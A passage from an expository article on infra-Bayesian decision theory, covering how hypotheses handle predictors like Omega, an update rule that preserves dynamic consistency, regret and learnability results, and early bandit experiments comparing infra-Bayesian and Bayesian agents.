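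To escape this result, the agent has to use its policy before it acts. When it evaluates the policy "one, both", it must first rule out every starting state that contains a different policy. In the table of four policies and four states, this leaves only the entries where the policy being evaluated matches the one in the state. These entries give the true losses, 0, 0, 1 and 0.999.

Kosoy and Appel distinguish three kinds of hypothesis. For each kind, they find a type of state that can represent every hypothesis of that kind and no others.

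| Kind of hypothesis | What a state contains | How the agent's choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | A policy and a complete history compatible with it | The agent rules out states with other policies at the start |
| Pseudocausal | A complete history | An action that doesn't match the history is a contradiction |
| Causal | A deterministic environment | The environment responds to each action |

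An acausal hypothesis can express any way in which the results depend on the agent's policy, including both versions of the transparent boxes, but the agent has to condition on its entire policy. The doctor who tests a patient for ten days has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, and almost all of them must have a minute probability under any single distribution. Since contradictions count as the best outcome, a policy that is unlikely under every distribution in the hypothesis looks almost perfect, just as going right did in the cosmic ray problem. To prevent this, the hypothesis must include, for every policy, a distribution under which the agent probably has that policy. If contradictions are infinitely good, every policy must be certain under at least one of the distributions, because otherwise it looks infinitely good.

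A pseudocausal hypothesis drops the policy and keeps the history. The agent no longer has to condition on anything at the start, and at each step it matters only whether its action matches the next action in the history. For the transparent boxes under Drescher's rule, three histories remain:

1. Box B is full, and the agent takes it alone and gets $1,000,000.
2. Box B is empty, and the agent takes it alone and gets nothing.
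3. Box B is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent that follows "one, both" contradicts only the second history, so its worst case is $1,000. In the acausal hypothesis, the third history was labeled "both, both", which would have excluded it for this agent. Removing the labels allows Omega to be wrong about the agent's policy. This doesn't change the best policy in the termite problem, but in the transparent boxes problem it removes the information the agent needs.

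In a causal hypothesis, a state is a function that returns an observation for every history and every possible next action. Every action has an ordinary result, so none leads to a contradiction. Causal hypotheses can describe any set of ordinary environments, but they can match other pseudocausal hypotheses only by using Nirvana.

Causal states also contain distinctions that no experience could reveal. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each is followed by one of two observations with equal probability. We can describe this as an even mixture of an environment that always returns the first observation and one that always returns the second. We can also describe it as an even mixture of an environment that copies the agent's action and one that returns the opposite. The agent's histories have the same probabilities either way, so the theory treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

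### Infinitesimal probabilities

Kosoy and Appel found a way to handle the transparent boxes while still describing the world as a set of environments. They looked at what happens as the predictor becomes perfect.

Suppose the agent follows "one, both" in an environment where the fixed policy is "both, both", and Nirvana is infinitely good. If Omega has any chance of filling box B by mistake, the agent has some chance of finding it full, taking it alone and reaching Nirvana. Its expected utility is therefore infinite, however small that chance is. As the chance of a mistake approaches zero, the environments approach a limit in which the agent can't reach Nirvana and its expected utility drops to that of $1,000.

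The fix is to record whether each history that ends in Nirvana is possible, separately from its probability. A possible history with zero probability gets the value 0⁺, an infinitesimal. The environment where "both, both" is fixed now leaves box B empty with probability 1 and fills it with probability 0⁺. An infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward still counts as infinitely good, so this environment is no longer the worst case for "one, both". The worst case is now $1,000,000 for "one, both" and still $1,000 for "both, both", as it should be.

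The infinitesimal marks can be derived from a definition of distance between distributions. Under this definition, two distributions stay well apart if one allows a Nirvana history that the other rules out, and shorter histories count for more. A sequence of environments that all allow Nirvana therefore can't approach one that rules it out. Adding the limits that are missing under this distance gives exactly the distributions with infinitesimal marks. Kosoy and Appel proved that every acausal hypothesis has an equivalent of this kind, and that removing Nirvana from that equivalent recovers the original.

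However, the repair brings back the infinite reward and the difficulties it caused elsewhere in the theory. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an infinitesimal chance of a contradiction adds nothing to a policy's value. The marks must also come from someone who already knows how Omega responds to each policy, since an agent will never observe an event with infinitesimal probability.

Another repair has the agent flip a coin before each round to determine whether it will do what it intends or the opposite. Omega knows how the coin landed and fills box B according to what the agent will actually do. Suppose the fixed policy is "both, both", meaning the agent intends to take both boxes whatever it sees, and the coin tells it to do the opposite. Omega then expects the agent to take only box B, so it fills the box. The agent sees the million and intends to take only box B, which contradicts the fixed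 policy. A wrong prediction about the agent's intentions therefore has a real chance of being exposed. The drawback is that the agent sometimes does the opposite of what it thinks best.

Another option is to leave the hypothesis in its acausal form rather than translate it into a set of environments. This is the simplest solution for an agent that can evaluate whole policies.

### Agreement with updateless decision theory

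Acausal hypotheses are general enough to reproduce the recommendations of updateless decision theory. Kosoy and Appel proved this for any set of policy-dependent environments that meets a continuity condition. Their acausal hypothesis consists of the distributions over histories that each environment produces under each policy, after some adjustments that don't affect the ranking of policies. The best policies under this hypothesis are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility across the original set of environments.

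If the set contains only one environment, there is no worst case to consider, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility ex ante, as in UDT. The theorem doesn't assume that the predictor is accurate, because a policy-dependent environment can respond to a policy in any way, including with random errors.

The continuity condition requires very late changes of policy to make little difference now. More exactly, for any tolerance, however small, there must be a time n such that if two policies agree until n, the probabilities of what happens now under those policies differ by less than the tolerance. The same n must work for every environment in the set.

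In a Newcomb game that goes on forever, with new boxes in each round, the condition allows Omega to follow the rule of filling today's box only if the agent would take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. Changing what the agent would do in round 1,000,000 then affects nothing before round 999,900. Omega may also consider the agent's whole future, as long as distant rounds have little weight. It could, for example, give a weight of 1/2 to the next round, 1/4 to the one after, and so on, and fill the box with a probability equal to the total weight of the rounds in which the agent would take one box. Changes beyond the next twenty rounds would then alter this probability by less than one in a million.

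The condition excludes a game in which Omega fills today's box only if the agent would take one box in every future round. An agent that would take one box for a billion rounds and then both boxes once finds today's box empty, while one that would never take both finds it full. Two policies can therefore agree for any finite number of rounds and still lead to completely different results today.

Without a condition like this, there may be no best policy. Suppose Omega pays an agent today according to when the agent would first press a button. If its policy is to press on day n, it gets 1 − 1/n dollars, and if its policy is never to press, it gets nothing. Pressing a day later always pays more, so no policy is best. As n grows, the policy "press on day n" agrees with "never press" for longer and longer, but its payoff approaches $1 instead of $0. Continuity rules out such jumps, and Kosoy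 and Appel use it to prove that a best policy exists.

But the condition also excludes games in which the best policy is obvious. For example, the theorem doesn't cover the game where Omega checks every future round, even though the agent should always take one box and UDT recommends this. Such a predictor is plausible, since anyone who reads a very simple program may be able to see that it will always take one box.

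It covers most of the standard problems, including Newcomb's problem with opaque or transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging, the termite letter and the five-and-ten problem. It does not cover the absent-minded driver, because the theory assumes that an agent knows its own history. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis and does not have to learn it.

### Asking which computations the world runs

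All of these hypotheses divide the world into an agent and an environment. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel remove this division. Each of their hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs, one of which is the agent. From this belief, they work out which programs the world runs and on which inputs. Roughly, the world runs a program on an input if the physical state carries information about the result.

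An agent's response to a situation can affect what happens even if that situation never arises. Suppose Omega leaves box B empty because the agent's program would take both boxes on seeing it full. The empty box then carries information about how the program responds to a full one. In this sense the world has run the program on the input "box B is full", although nobody ever sees a full box.

To evaluate a policy, a physicalist agent rules out the possibilities in which its program would respond differently from that policy. With the transparent boxes, an agent evaluating "one, both" would rule out every case in which its program takes both boxes on seeing B full. This would exclude the cases that cause the trouble, in which Omega correctly foresees that response and leaves B empty. The effect is similar to conditioning on a policy in an acausal hypothesis.

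The agent is responsible only for what its program does with real memories, meaning histories in which the world has actually run the program at each earlier step and obtained the recorded actions. Kosoy and Appel contrast this with UDT, under which an agent is also responsible for copies of itself that someone has given false memories. They consider that unfair, because an agent can't learn anything unless it can trust its own memory. They describe their exact rule as tentative.

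The new theory doesn't yet settle how to treat predictors in general. Kosoy and Appel proved that, for causal hypotheses, a selfish agent (one that cares only about its own actions and observations) assigns each policy the same loss as in the older theory. This isn't true for pseudocausal hypotheses. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that otherwise never arises, the agent may have to count the loss in that situation as its own, because the simulation runs the same program. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with other goals could avoid this, but they leave for later work both the details and the question of how pseudocausality is related to the restriction to real memories.

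The theory also limits what an agent can want. Running more computations in the world can never increase the agent's loss. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse, even if that copy's life is miserable. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people seem able to prefer that some lives never happen, and are unsure whether the fault lies in the theory or in how people think about such cases.

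## Updating on a history without losing the other branches

An updateless agent could work out its whole policy before it observes anything and then look up what to do at each step. Learning agents usually revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and use them to choose the next action. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update of this kind that would still lead to the choices the agent would have planned at the start.

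If a hypothesis is a set of distributions, an agent can update it by conditioning each distribution on what the agent has observed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes this as perhaps the standard method, but shows that it can be wrong for an agent that judges by the worst case, and that the best rule is sometimes to ignore the observation.

Suppose a doctor knows that 60% of her patients have a disease, but has no idea how a new test is related to it. If she conditions each distribution consistent with what she knows on a positive result, the probability of disease could be anything from 0 to 1, so neither diagnosis has a better worst case. But if she plans ahead, she can diagnose the disease whatever the result and be right 60% of the time. If she lets the test decide, she might be wrong every time. To agree with her plan after seeing the result,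 she has to keep counting the patients who would have tested differently.

### Off-history policies

An agent's reward in another branch usually depends on what it would have done there. The update therefore starts from an off-history policy, written π¬h, which specifies what the agent does everywhere except from the history h onwards. This policy must also prescribe every action in h, because otherwise it could not produce h.

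Suppose the doctor tests a patient on Monday and Tuesday. Monday's test is positive, she treats the patient, and Tuesday's test is negative, so her history is +T−. An off-history policy for +T− assigns an action to each of the five observation strings other than +−, and it must prescribe treatment after +. The remaining four strings each allow two actions, so there are sixteen off-history policies.

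A continuation σ specifies what the agent does from h onwards. Joining it to the off-history policy π¬h gives a complete policy, π¬h • σ, which follows σ from h onwards and π¬h everywhere else. The doctor has two continuations, treating and waiting, so joining produces 32 policies, which are exactly those compatible with +T−.

An agent that updates in this way therefore considers only policies in Π(h). If it refused the first of Omega's two requests for $100, it can't update using a policy of paying that request, because that policy is incompatible with its history.

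### Keeping one branch and storing the value of the rest

Like conditioning, the new update deletes the histories that didn't happen. But it first records their value, and it doesn't divide the remaining probabilities by their sum.

To make room for this record, Kosoy and Appel replace each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m gives each history a weight, and the weights need not add up to 1. The constant b is an amount of utility that the agent counts whatever happens next. If U is the utility function, the pair is worth

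Σ m(x) × U(x) + b,

where the sum runs over the histories x. At the start, m is an ordinary distribution and b is 0. For each continuation, the agent takes the pairs that the joined policy leads to and changes each of them as follows:

1. Keep the weight of every history that begins with h.
2. Multiply the weight of every other history by its utility, and add the results to b.
3. Set the weights of those other histories to 0.

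Aryal and colleagues, who programmed this rule, write it in one line. If L is 1 for histories that begin with h and 0 for all others, then

(m, b) becomes (mL, b + m((1 − L)U)),

where m(f) means the sum of f weighted by m.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent updates on heads. It has no decision to make after tails, so its off-history policy is empty.

| Continuation after heads | Kept from heads | Stored from tails | Total | Ordinary conditioning |
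|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updated agent pays, and the totals equal the ex ante values. An agent that conditions on heads drops the stored $5,000 and refuses to pay.

The stored amount differs between the two rows because Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. In an ordinary environment, nothing the agent does after h can affect the other branches. If the hypothesis is also a single distribution, every continuation has the same constant, so the constant can't affect the choice. This is why the street vendor can forget about "sun" once she has heard "rain".

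Aryal and colleagues tested this agreement with ordinary updating in four problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward. They gave their infra-Bayesian agent a single pair containing the same possibilities as a Bayesian agent's prior. When both agents used the same random numbers, their results were identical.

Even when the constant is zero, dividing can change the agent's choice. Suppose Parfit's driver correctly predicts 99% of the time whether the hitchhiker will pay. Let dying in the desert have utility 0, reaching the city and paying 0.4, and reaching the city without paying 0.5. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, the histories it has ruled out all end in death, so the constant is zero. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Dividing by the probability of reaching the city under each policy, 0.99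 and 0.01, would turn these into 0.4 and 0.5, and the hitchhiker would refuse.

The constant can also matter when nobody is predicting the agent. The urn in the earlier example holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The player wins $90 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on red or black for the same prize. If k of the balls are black, then when she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she stores (60 − k)/90 × $90, or 60 − k dollars, as the constant. A bet on black adds k dollars, which makes the total $60 whatever k is. A bet on red adds $30, which makes the total 90 − k dollars, and that may be as low as $30. She therefore bets on black, as she planned to, instead of switching to red.

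### The same update with a policy fixed in each environment

In the version of the theory that fixes a policy inside each environment, the constant belongs to the environment rather than to the agent's continuation. The formal theory also rescales utilities to run from 0 to 1. In counterfactual mugging, losing $100 has utility 0, getting nothing has utility of about 0.01, and gaining $10,000 has utility 1. A contradiction also has utility 1.

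| Policy fixed in the environment | Stored from tails | Total if the agent pays | Total if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Refuse | 0.005 | 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01 |

If the agent acts against the fixed policy after heads, the heads branch is a contradiction and contributes 0.5 × 1. The worst case is 0.5 if the agent pays and 0.01 if it refuses, so it pays.

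In Kosoy and Appel's first version, Nirvana has infinite reward. Before each update, this version discards any distribution that assigns positive probability to Nirvana outside the history h, so that the stored constant stays finite.

### An earlier rule from economics

Kosoy credits the rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who formulated it in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) in terms of preferences between acts. The new part, according to Kosoy, is combining the rule with a theory of learning.

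The economist Pires explains that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach, an agent that learns an event has happened must assume some payoff for the case in which it hadn't. This payoff makes no difference for an ordinary expected utility maximizer, but it can change which act is best for an agent that judges by the worst case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler argue for assuming that the agent would have received the best possible prize if the event had not occurred. This assumption suits a pessimist because it makes the actual event a disappointment. The agent then keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and conditions them on the event.

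Kosoy and Appel also assume the best outcome when the agent rules out its own alternative actions. But when an observation rules out a history, they use the utility the agent would have received there. If the agent in counterfactual mugging instead assumed a utility of 1 after tails whether it paid or refused, both choices would have the same constant, so it would refuse.

### The dynamic consistency theorem

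The totals calculated so far are already enough to choose by. For the general theory, Kosoy and Appel also shift and stretch them so that values after the update again run from 0 to 1. Let V be the worst-case value of a policy at the start, and let Vₕ be the worst-case value of a continuation after this rescaled update. For a given off-history policy,

V(π¬h • σ) = c + P × Vₕ(σ).

Here c is the lowest value, over all continuations, that the agent could have if every history that begins with h were worth 0. The scale factor P is the highest value the agent could guarantee itself if all those histories were worth 1, minus c. Neither c nor P depends on which continuation the agent is considering.

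The dynamic consistency theorem follows from this equation. If P is above zero, then for any two continuations σ and τ,

Vₕ(σ) > Vₕ(τ) exactly when V(π¬h • σ) > V(π¬h • τ),

and the same holds for "less than" and "equal to". In words, if the agent prefers one continuation to another after updating, it would also have preferred that continuation at the start, given the same behaviour elsewhere. If P is zero, the update is undefined, but then all continuations had the same value at the start.

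Kosoy and Appel also prove that updating twice is equivalent to updating once on the longer history, so the agent can update step by step.

The scale factor P takes the place of the probability of h, and equals it for a single ordinary environment. With a prior over several hypotheses, the agent updates by something like Bayes' rule. When it observes h, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's own P. A hypothesis drops out if nothing that happens after h could change its worst-case value.

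But these factors, unlike probabilities, don't always add up to 1. Suppose the vendor knows only that the chance of a wet day is between 0.4 and 0.7. If the kind of day that didn't happen is worth 0, the factor is 0.4 for a wet day and 0.3 for a dry one, which add up to 0.7. If it is worth 1, the factors are 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3.

It is better to think of P as how much the agent has at stake after h. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time, yet P is about 0.995. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent would get 1 if the heads branch were worth 1 and it paid, and almost nothing if the heads branch were worth 0 and it refused. Its payoff depends almost entirely on what happens after heads, because what Omega does after tails depends on that too.

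### Why the earlier judgment should count

One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked why an agent should defer to its past self when it now has more information. The theorem shows only that the two selves agree if the agent updates by this rule, not that the agent should defer. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that deference matters for designing algorithms because guarantees about a learner's performance are stated from the point of view of its prior. An algorithm meant to meet those guarantees should therefore remain consistent with that prior.

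Kosoy also accepts that an agent may have good reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning, for example if it has run computations in the meantime. The agent can treat the results of those computations as further observations and apply the usual rule again.

### What the agent must know about itself

The off-history policy is fixed in the theorem's comparison of continuations, so the theorem can't be used to correct a bad off-history policy. In the earlier example, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. If its off-history policy is to take $10 after tails, then after heads it should take $10 too. The agent is dynamically consistent, but it earns half of what it could have by taking $20 in both cases.

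The agent can do even worse if it is wrong about what it would do. If it believes it would take $20 after tails but would actually take $10, it takes $20 after heads and gets nothing. The update gives the right answer for the off-history policy the agent assumes, which may not be the policy it has.

The amount of self-knowledge required grows very quickly. The doctor who tests a patient for ten days has a policy of 2,046 instructions. When she updates on the tenth result, her past actions settle nine of them and one is still open. She has to supply the other 2,036, all for results she never saw.

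She could know them if she had worked out the best policy for all ten days at the start. But then she could look up what to do on the tenth day and wouldn't need to update. Updating would save her work only if she could find out what she would have done in the other branches, or at least what it would have been worth, without solving the whole problem first. Kosoy and Appel admit that real agents don't know their entire off-history policy. They describe the requirement as part of a theoretical standard for comparing practical methods against.

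Aryal and colleagues' program doesn't test this requirement, because it handles only problems in which the agent faces the same choice every round. They leave decisions that unfold over several steps to later work. The program does show that the arithmetic can be manageable when the set is simple. The update turns straight lines into straight lines, so if a set has finitely many corners, only those corners need to be updated.

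The stored constant also makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. Two Bayesians with the same prior and evidence end up with the same beliefs even if their utility functions differ, but two infra-Bayesians in that position may end up with different updated hypotheses because they store different constants. If an agent's goals change after it has updated, its constants still give the value of the other branches under the old goals, and it can't recalculate them unless it has kept a description of those branches.

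The agent must also remember its history, or at least the measures and constants calculated from that history. An agent that can't tell which of two histories it is in, like the absent-minded driver, doesn't know which weights to keep and which to turn into stored utility.

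## Learning from repeated play

Updating correctly keeps an agent's later choices in line with its prior, but it doesn't guarantee that those choices turn out well. In most of the examples so far, the agent already had the right hypothesis and only had to find the best policy. A learner starts with many hypotheses and has to find out which game it is playing, so it needs to play more than once.

### Regret and learnability

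Suppose the agent plays an endless series of episodes, each with a loss between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later episodes count. Episode k, counting from 0, has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, so the weights add up to 1. The first 100 episodes carry about 63% of the weight if γ is 0.99, but only about 10% if γ is 0.999. As γ approaches 1, an early period of trial and error therefore adds less and less to the agent's total weighted loss.

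Let L(π, Λ) be the worst-case expected loss of the policy π under the hypothesis Λ. The regret of π is

Reg(π, Λ) = L(π, Λ) − the lowest L(π′, Λ) of any policy π′.

Regret is how much worse the agent does than one that knew Λ from the start. A set of hypotheses is learnable if we can choose one policy for each γ, the same for every hypothesis in the set, so that the regret under each hypothesis goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

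Some sets of hypotheses aren't learnable. Suppose that under one hypothesis, going left at the start brings the lowest possible loss forever and going right brings the highest, while under another hypothesis the results are reversed. Whichever way the agent goes, its regret under one of the two hypotheses is 1. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls such an irrevocable choice a trap, and notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how an agent should deal with traps, although the real world is full of them.

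Bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", have no traps. In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a credal set, and Murphy picks a distribution from it at each pull. Any set of such hypotheses is learnable. The learner can mostly pull the arm with the lowest average loss so far and try the others more and more rarely. If the best arm guarantees an expected loss of at most v, then after many pulls its average loss is almost certainly at most slightly above v, whatever Murphy does. The learner mostly stops pulling any arm whose average rises above that level, so its average loss ends up at v or below.

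Several infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be true at once, because each only partly describes the world. Suppose the street vendor can't buy forecasts and considers two hypotheses about the chance of a wet day. If it is between 0.2 and 0.7, umbrellas guarantee her an average of $20 and ice cream $18. If it is between 0.2 and 0.3, ice cream guarantees $42. When the second hypothesis is true, so is the first, and she must average nearly $42 to have low regret under both. Umbrellas would then bring in at most $30 on average, so she has to learn to load ice cream. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make the general point that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

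### Why an optimal policy learns

An agent with a prior over hypotheses can simply choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss on average, weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability. If the set of hypotheses is learnable and countable, and each has a probability above zero, this policy learns all of them:

1. Because the set is learnable, some choice of policies has regret that goes to zero under each hypothesis. The average regret of these policies also goes to zero, since finitely many hypotheses hold nearly all of the prior probability and regret never exceeds 1.
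2. The optimal policy has the lowest average loss, so its average regret is at least as low and also goes to zero.
3. Regret is never negative, so under a hypothesis with prior probability w, the regret is at most the average regret divided by w. This goes to zero too.

If the average regret is 0.0001, the regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1% is at most 0.01. For a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, the limit is 100, which is too high to constrain the regret. Learning an unlikely hypothesis may be worthwhile only if the agent has a very long future.

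Ordinary Bayesian learners have the same guarantee, with environments in place of infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian result covers more because its hypotheses can leave things unspecified or describe a predictor. In both cases, finding the optimal policy usually takes too much computation, so researchers also look for simpler algorithms with low regret.

### A predictor that sometimes errs

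Repetition can also correct a model that gives the wrong answer for a single episode. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, Gelb's model ranks "one, both" (take only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty) and "both, both" equally. Suppose Omega makes one kind of mistake. When it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million, it still fills box B with probability ε. We can assign losses of 0 to $1,001,000, 0.001 to $1,000,000, and 0.999 to $1,000.

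Suppose the agent follows "one, both" while the state contains "both, both". With probability 1 − ε, box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as the state's policy prescribes. With probability ε, box B is full and the agent takes it alone, which contradicts the state's policy, so this probability mass disappears. The expected loss is (1 − ε) × 0.999. An agent that follows "both, both" has the same expected loss in this state, because it gets $1,001,000 whenever B is full. In this model, one episode still can't distinguish the two policies.

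When there are several episodes, a contradiction in any one episode removes the whole history, including the losses from the other episodes. If Omega expects "both, both" every time, the only history left for "one, both" is the one where box B is always empty, and its mass after n episodes is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The average loss per episode is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ × 0.999 for "one, both", but it stays at (1 − ε) × 0.999 for "both, both".

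If ε is 0.1, the remaining mass is 0.9 after one episode, 0.35 after ten, and less than 0.00003 after a hundred. But this is the agent's loss under only one description of Omega, in which it misjudges the agent every time. Murphy can do more harm by having Omega misjudge the agent in only m of the n episodes, which makes the average loss

0.9ᵐ × (0.999m + 0.001(n − m)) / n.

The worst case is the highest value of this formula for any m.

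| Episodes | "One, both", misjudged every time | "One, both", worst case | "Both, both", worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.035 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.004 | 0.899 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

In 100 episodes, Murphy does the most harm with nine misjudgments. The resulting loss of 0.035 is more than a thousand times the loss from constant misjudgment. But it falls towards 0.001, the true loss of an agent that gets $1,000,000 every time, as the number of episodes grows, so "one, both" becomes clearly preferable in the model.

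The number of episodes this takes depends on ε. If Omega makes its mistake once in a million times, the mass takes about 700,000 episodes to halve. If Omega is perfect, no mass ever disappears and repetition doesn't help.

### The optimality theorem

Gelb proved in 2025 that repetition has this effect in every pseudocausal problem, roughly one where any harmful misjudgment has some chance of being exposed. If such a problem repeats forever, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest true loss as γ approaches 1. If the agent's policies also come arbitrarily close to the best in the model, they do the same in the actual problem.

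The worst-case loss in the model is never below the true loss, because Murphy can always choose states that match the agent's policy. For the other half of the argument, suppose the agent follows a suitable best policy in every episode. By pseudocausality, any misjudgment that makes an episode worse than it should be also removes some probability mass. Since there are finitely many cases, each such episode leaves at most a fraction k of the mass, for some fixed k below 1.

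Murphy can therefore cause little loss, because many harmful episodes leave almost no mass and a few carry almost no weight. Suppose k is 0.9 and γ is 0.9999. If 100 or more episodes are harmful, less than 0.003% of the mass remains, so the total loss is below 0.00003. If fewer than 100 are harmful, they carry less than 1% of the weight, so they add less than 0.01 to the loss.

This theorem is about an agent that already has the right model. Combined with the earlier result, it also applies to an agent that has to learn the model. If the model belongs to a learnable set of hypotheses, the regret of an optimal policy for a prior over that set goes to zero under the model. By the theorem, the policy's true loss then approaches the lowest possible.

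The transparent-boxes problem with a perfect predictor is not pseudocausal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Kosoy has leaned towards the view that we shouldn't expect a learning agent to succeed in such problems. To learn, an agent has to discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, but these problems require it to keep following that hypothesis's best policy even then. A critic of the theory replied that he still expects learning agents to solve such problems.

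An agent could also try whole policies one after another. If Omega foresees which policy the agent will use in each episode, the agent will discover that "one, both" earns $1,000,000. Kosoy thinks this kind of blind trial and error misses the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world.

### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability sets no limit on how long the agent takes to learn. To measure how fast it learns, researchers usually add up its regret over T rounds and ask how the total grows with T. If the total grows like √T, playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies it by 10 and cuts the average per round to a tenth.

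Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved bounds of this kind for infra-Bayesian bandits with a linear structure. Total regret here is the shortfall from what the best arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, so the learner doesn't have to match the arm that would have been best in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy explain this choice by citing an earlier result that, in multi-step decisions, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

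Appel and Kosoy kept the √T growth for linear bandits and made the bound proportional to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. They also studied episodes of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, where Murphy influences each move from one state to the next. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on total regret over T episodes is H√(S³AT). The previous bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows like T^(2/3). With 1,000 times as many episodes, the new bound grows about 32-fold and the old one 100-fold. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

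*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which each arm and each outcome is a point in a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome of each arm must satisfy. For example, the equations might fix the sum of two measurements and let Murphy choose how to split it between them.

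A simpler version of their learner works in blocks of rounds. It keeps a region of combinations of arms and outcomes that it considers possible, and proceeds as follows:

1. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes in the region.
2. Pull the chosen arm throughout the block and average the outcomes, which reduces the noise.
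3. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The learner is optimistic because it leaves out bad outcomes that it has not yet seen. When Murphy produces one, the region grows, and it can grow only a limited number of times. If Murphy never uses some of the outcomes open to him, the learner never needs to learn about them. This version has regret of about T^(2/3), which the full algorithm lowers to about √T.

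No learner can do better than √T here, apart from logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the limit. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

These bounds show that agents can learn some infra-Bayesian hypotheses at the same rate as ordinary ones. The bounds are for credal sets, in which no probability mass disappears, so they don't directly cover Gelb's model of predictors.

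### The first program

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first program that applies the theory to reinforcement learning. It handles only stateless problems, in which nothing carries over between rounds except what the agent has learned.

In one test, each arm pays 1 or nothing, and the chance of a payment changes every round in a way the agent can't predict. The chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior, and if it is certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls the first arm. Compared with the better arm in the actual environment, the infra-Bayesian agent can lose up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, and this Bayesian agent up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior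 would also pull the second arm. Neither agent learns anything in this test, so their regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The agents do learn in a second test, where they repeatedly choose between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents don't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both safe and risky worlds without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. One kind of Bayesian agent is greedy and always chooses the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling: it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy for the actual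 world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
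| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. Its caution hurts its performance when most worlds are safe. Judging from the figures, each run lasted 100 rounds, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times in the median run.

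They also imply that each pull of the better arm in a risky world has a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 per pull. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often, it should avoid that arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%, because 0.04 × 10 equals the 0.4 it would gain. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in the table therefore depends on comparing it with Bayesians whose prior for a risky world is below 4%. The agents' hypotheses also always include the actual world, so the test doesn't show how they would perform in a world that none of them describes.

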